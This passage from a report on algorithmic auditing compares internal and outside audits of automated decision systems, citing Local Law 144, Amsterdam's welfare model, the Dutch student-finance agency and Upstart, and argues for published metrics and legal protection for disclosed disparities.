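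Internal auditors have no authority to decide whether a welfare policy is just, but they can check whether anyone properly decided on its purpose. They can ask for the document that records the decision and the name of whoever approved it. If no such document exists, they should report that to the board. Managers may object that the policy's purpose is none of the auditors' business, so the written scope of the audit should allow auditors to question it. That permission will be hard to add once management dislikes the answer.

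### Internal audit, outside audit and publication

Outside auditors have less to lose than internal ones by reporting a fault, and publishing their work lets other people check it. *Auditing Work* cites research from other fields which found that independent audits tend to be better than internal ones. But if an outside audit is confidential, the public still can't check it and has to trust the auditor instead of the organisation.

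Local Law 144 requires an outside auditor and published results, but its record is poor. The employer decides whether the law applies, then chooses and pays the auditor. Until recently, hardly anyone checked the result. Outside auditors also struggled to get data, and their independence did not help when they could see only what others chose to provide. Interviewees said that vendors resisted handing data over and that non-disclosure agreements got in the way, and one called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party".

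Internal auditors have access that outsiders lack, and can test a change before it affects anybody. An annual outside audit might report a faulty filter only after it has refused people for eleven months, while an internal auditor could find it in the first week. One interviewee said that audits gave a company a single document describing its system. Another said that such a document helped staff see that they could have a say in how the company used AI.

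Most of the audits in earlier sections that had real consequences combined inside access with outside pressure. Amsterdam dropped its welfare model after its own tests, and ran journalists' tests as well. The Dutch student-finance agency commissioned its audit only after the press reported a disparity. The lender Upstart opened its model to monitors under an agreement with two advocacy groups. The monitors published their reports, so the public knows where Upstart rejected their advice.

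For most deployers, it makes sense to have internal auditors do the detailed work throughout the year and an outside auditor repeat some of it. The organisation should then publish at least the metrics for each kind of decision, the number of people whose group is not recorded and the faults not yet fixed. Plaintiffs can use the published figures, so the employers that measure bias most carefully may take the greatest legal risk. Legislators could reduce that risk by giving some legal protection to organisations that publish a disparity and correct it by a deadline. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body had offered such protection to employers that publish audits under a local law.
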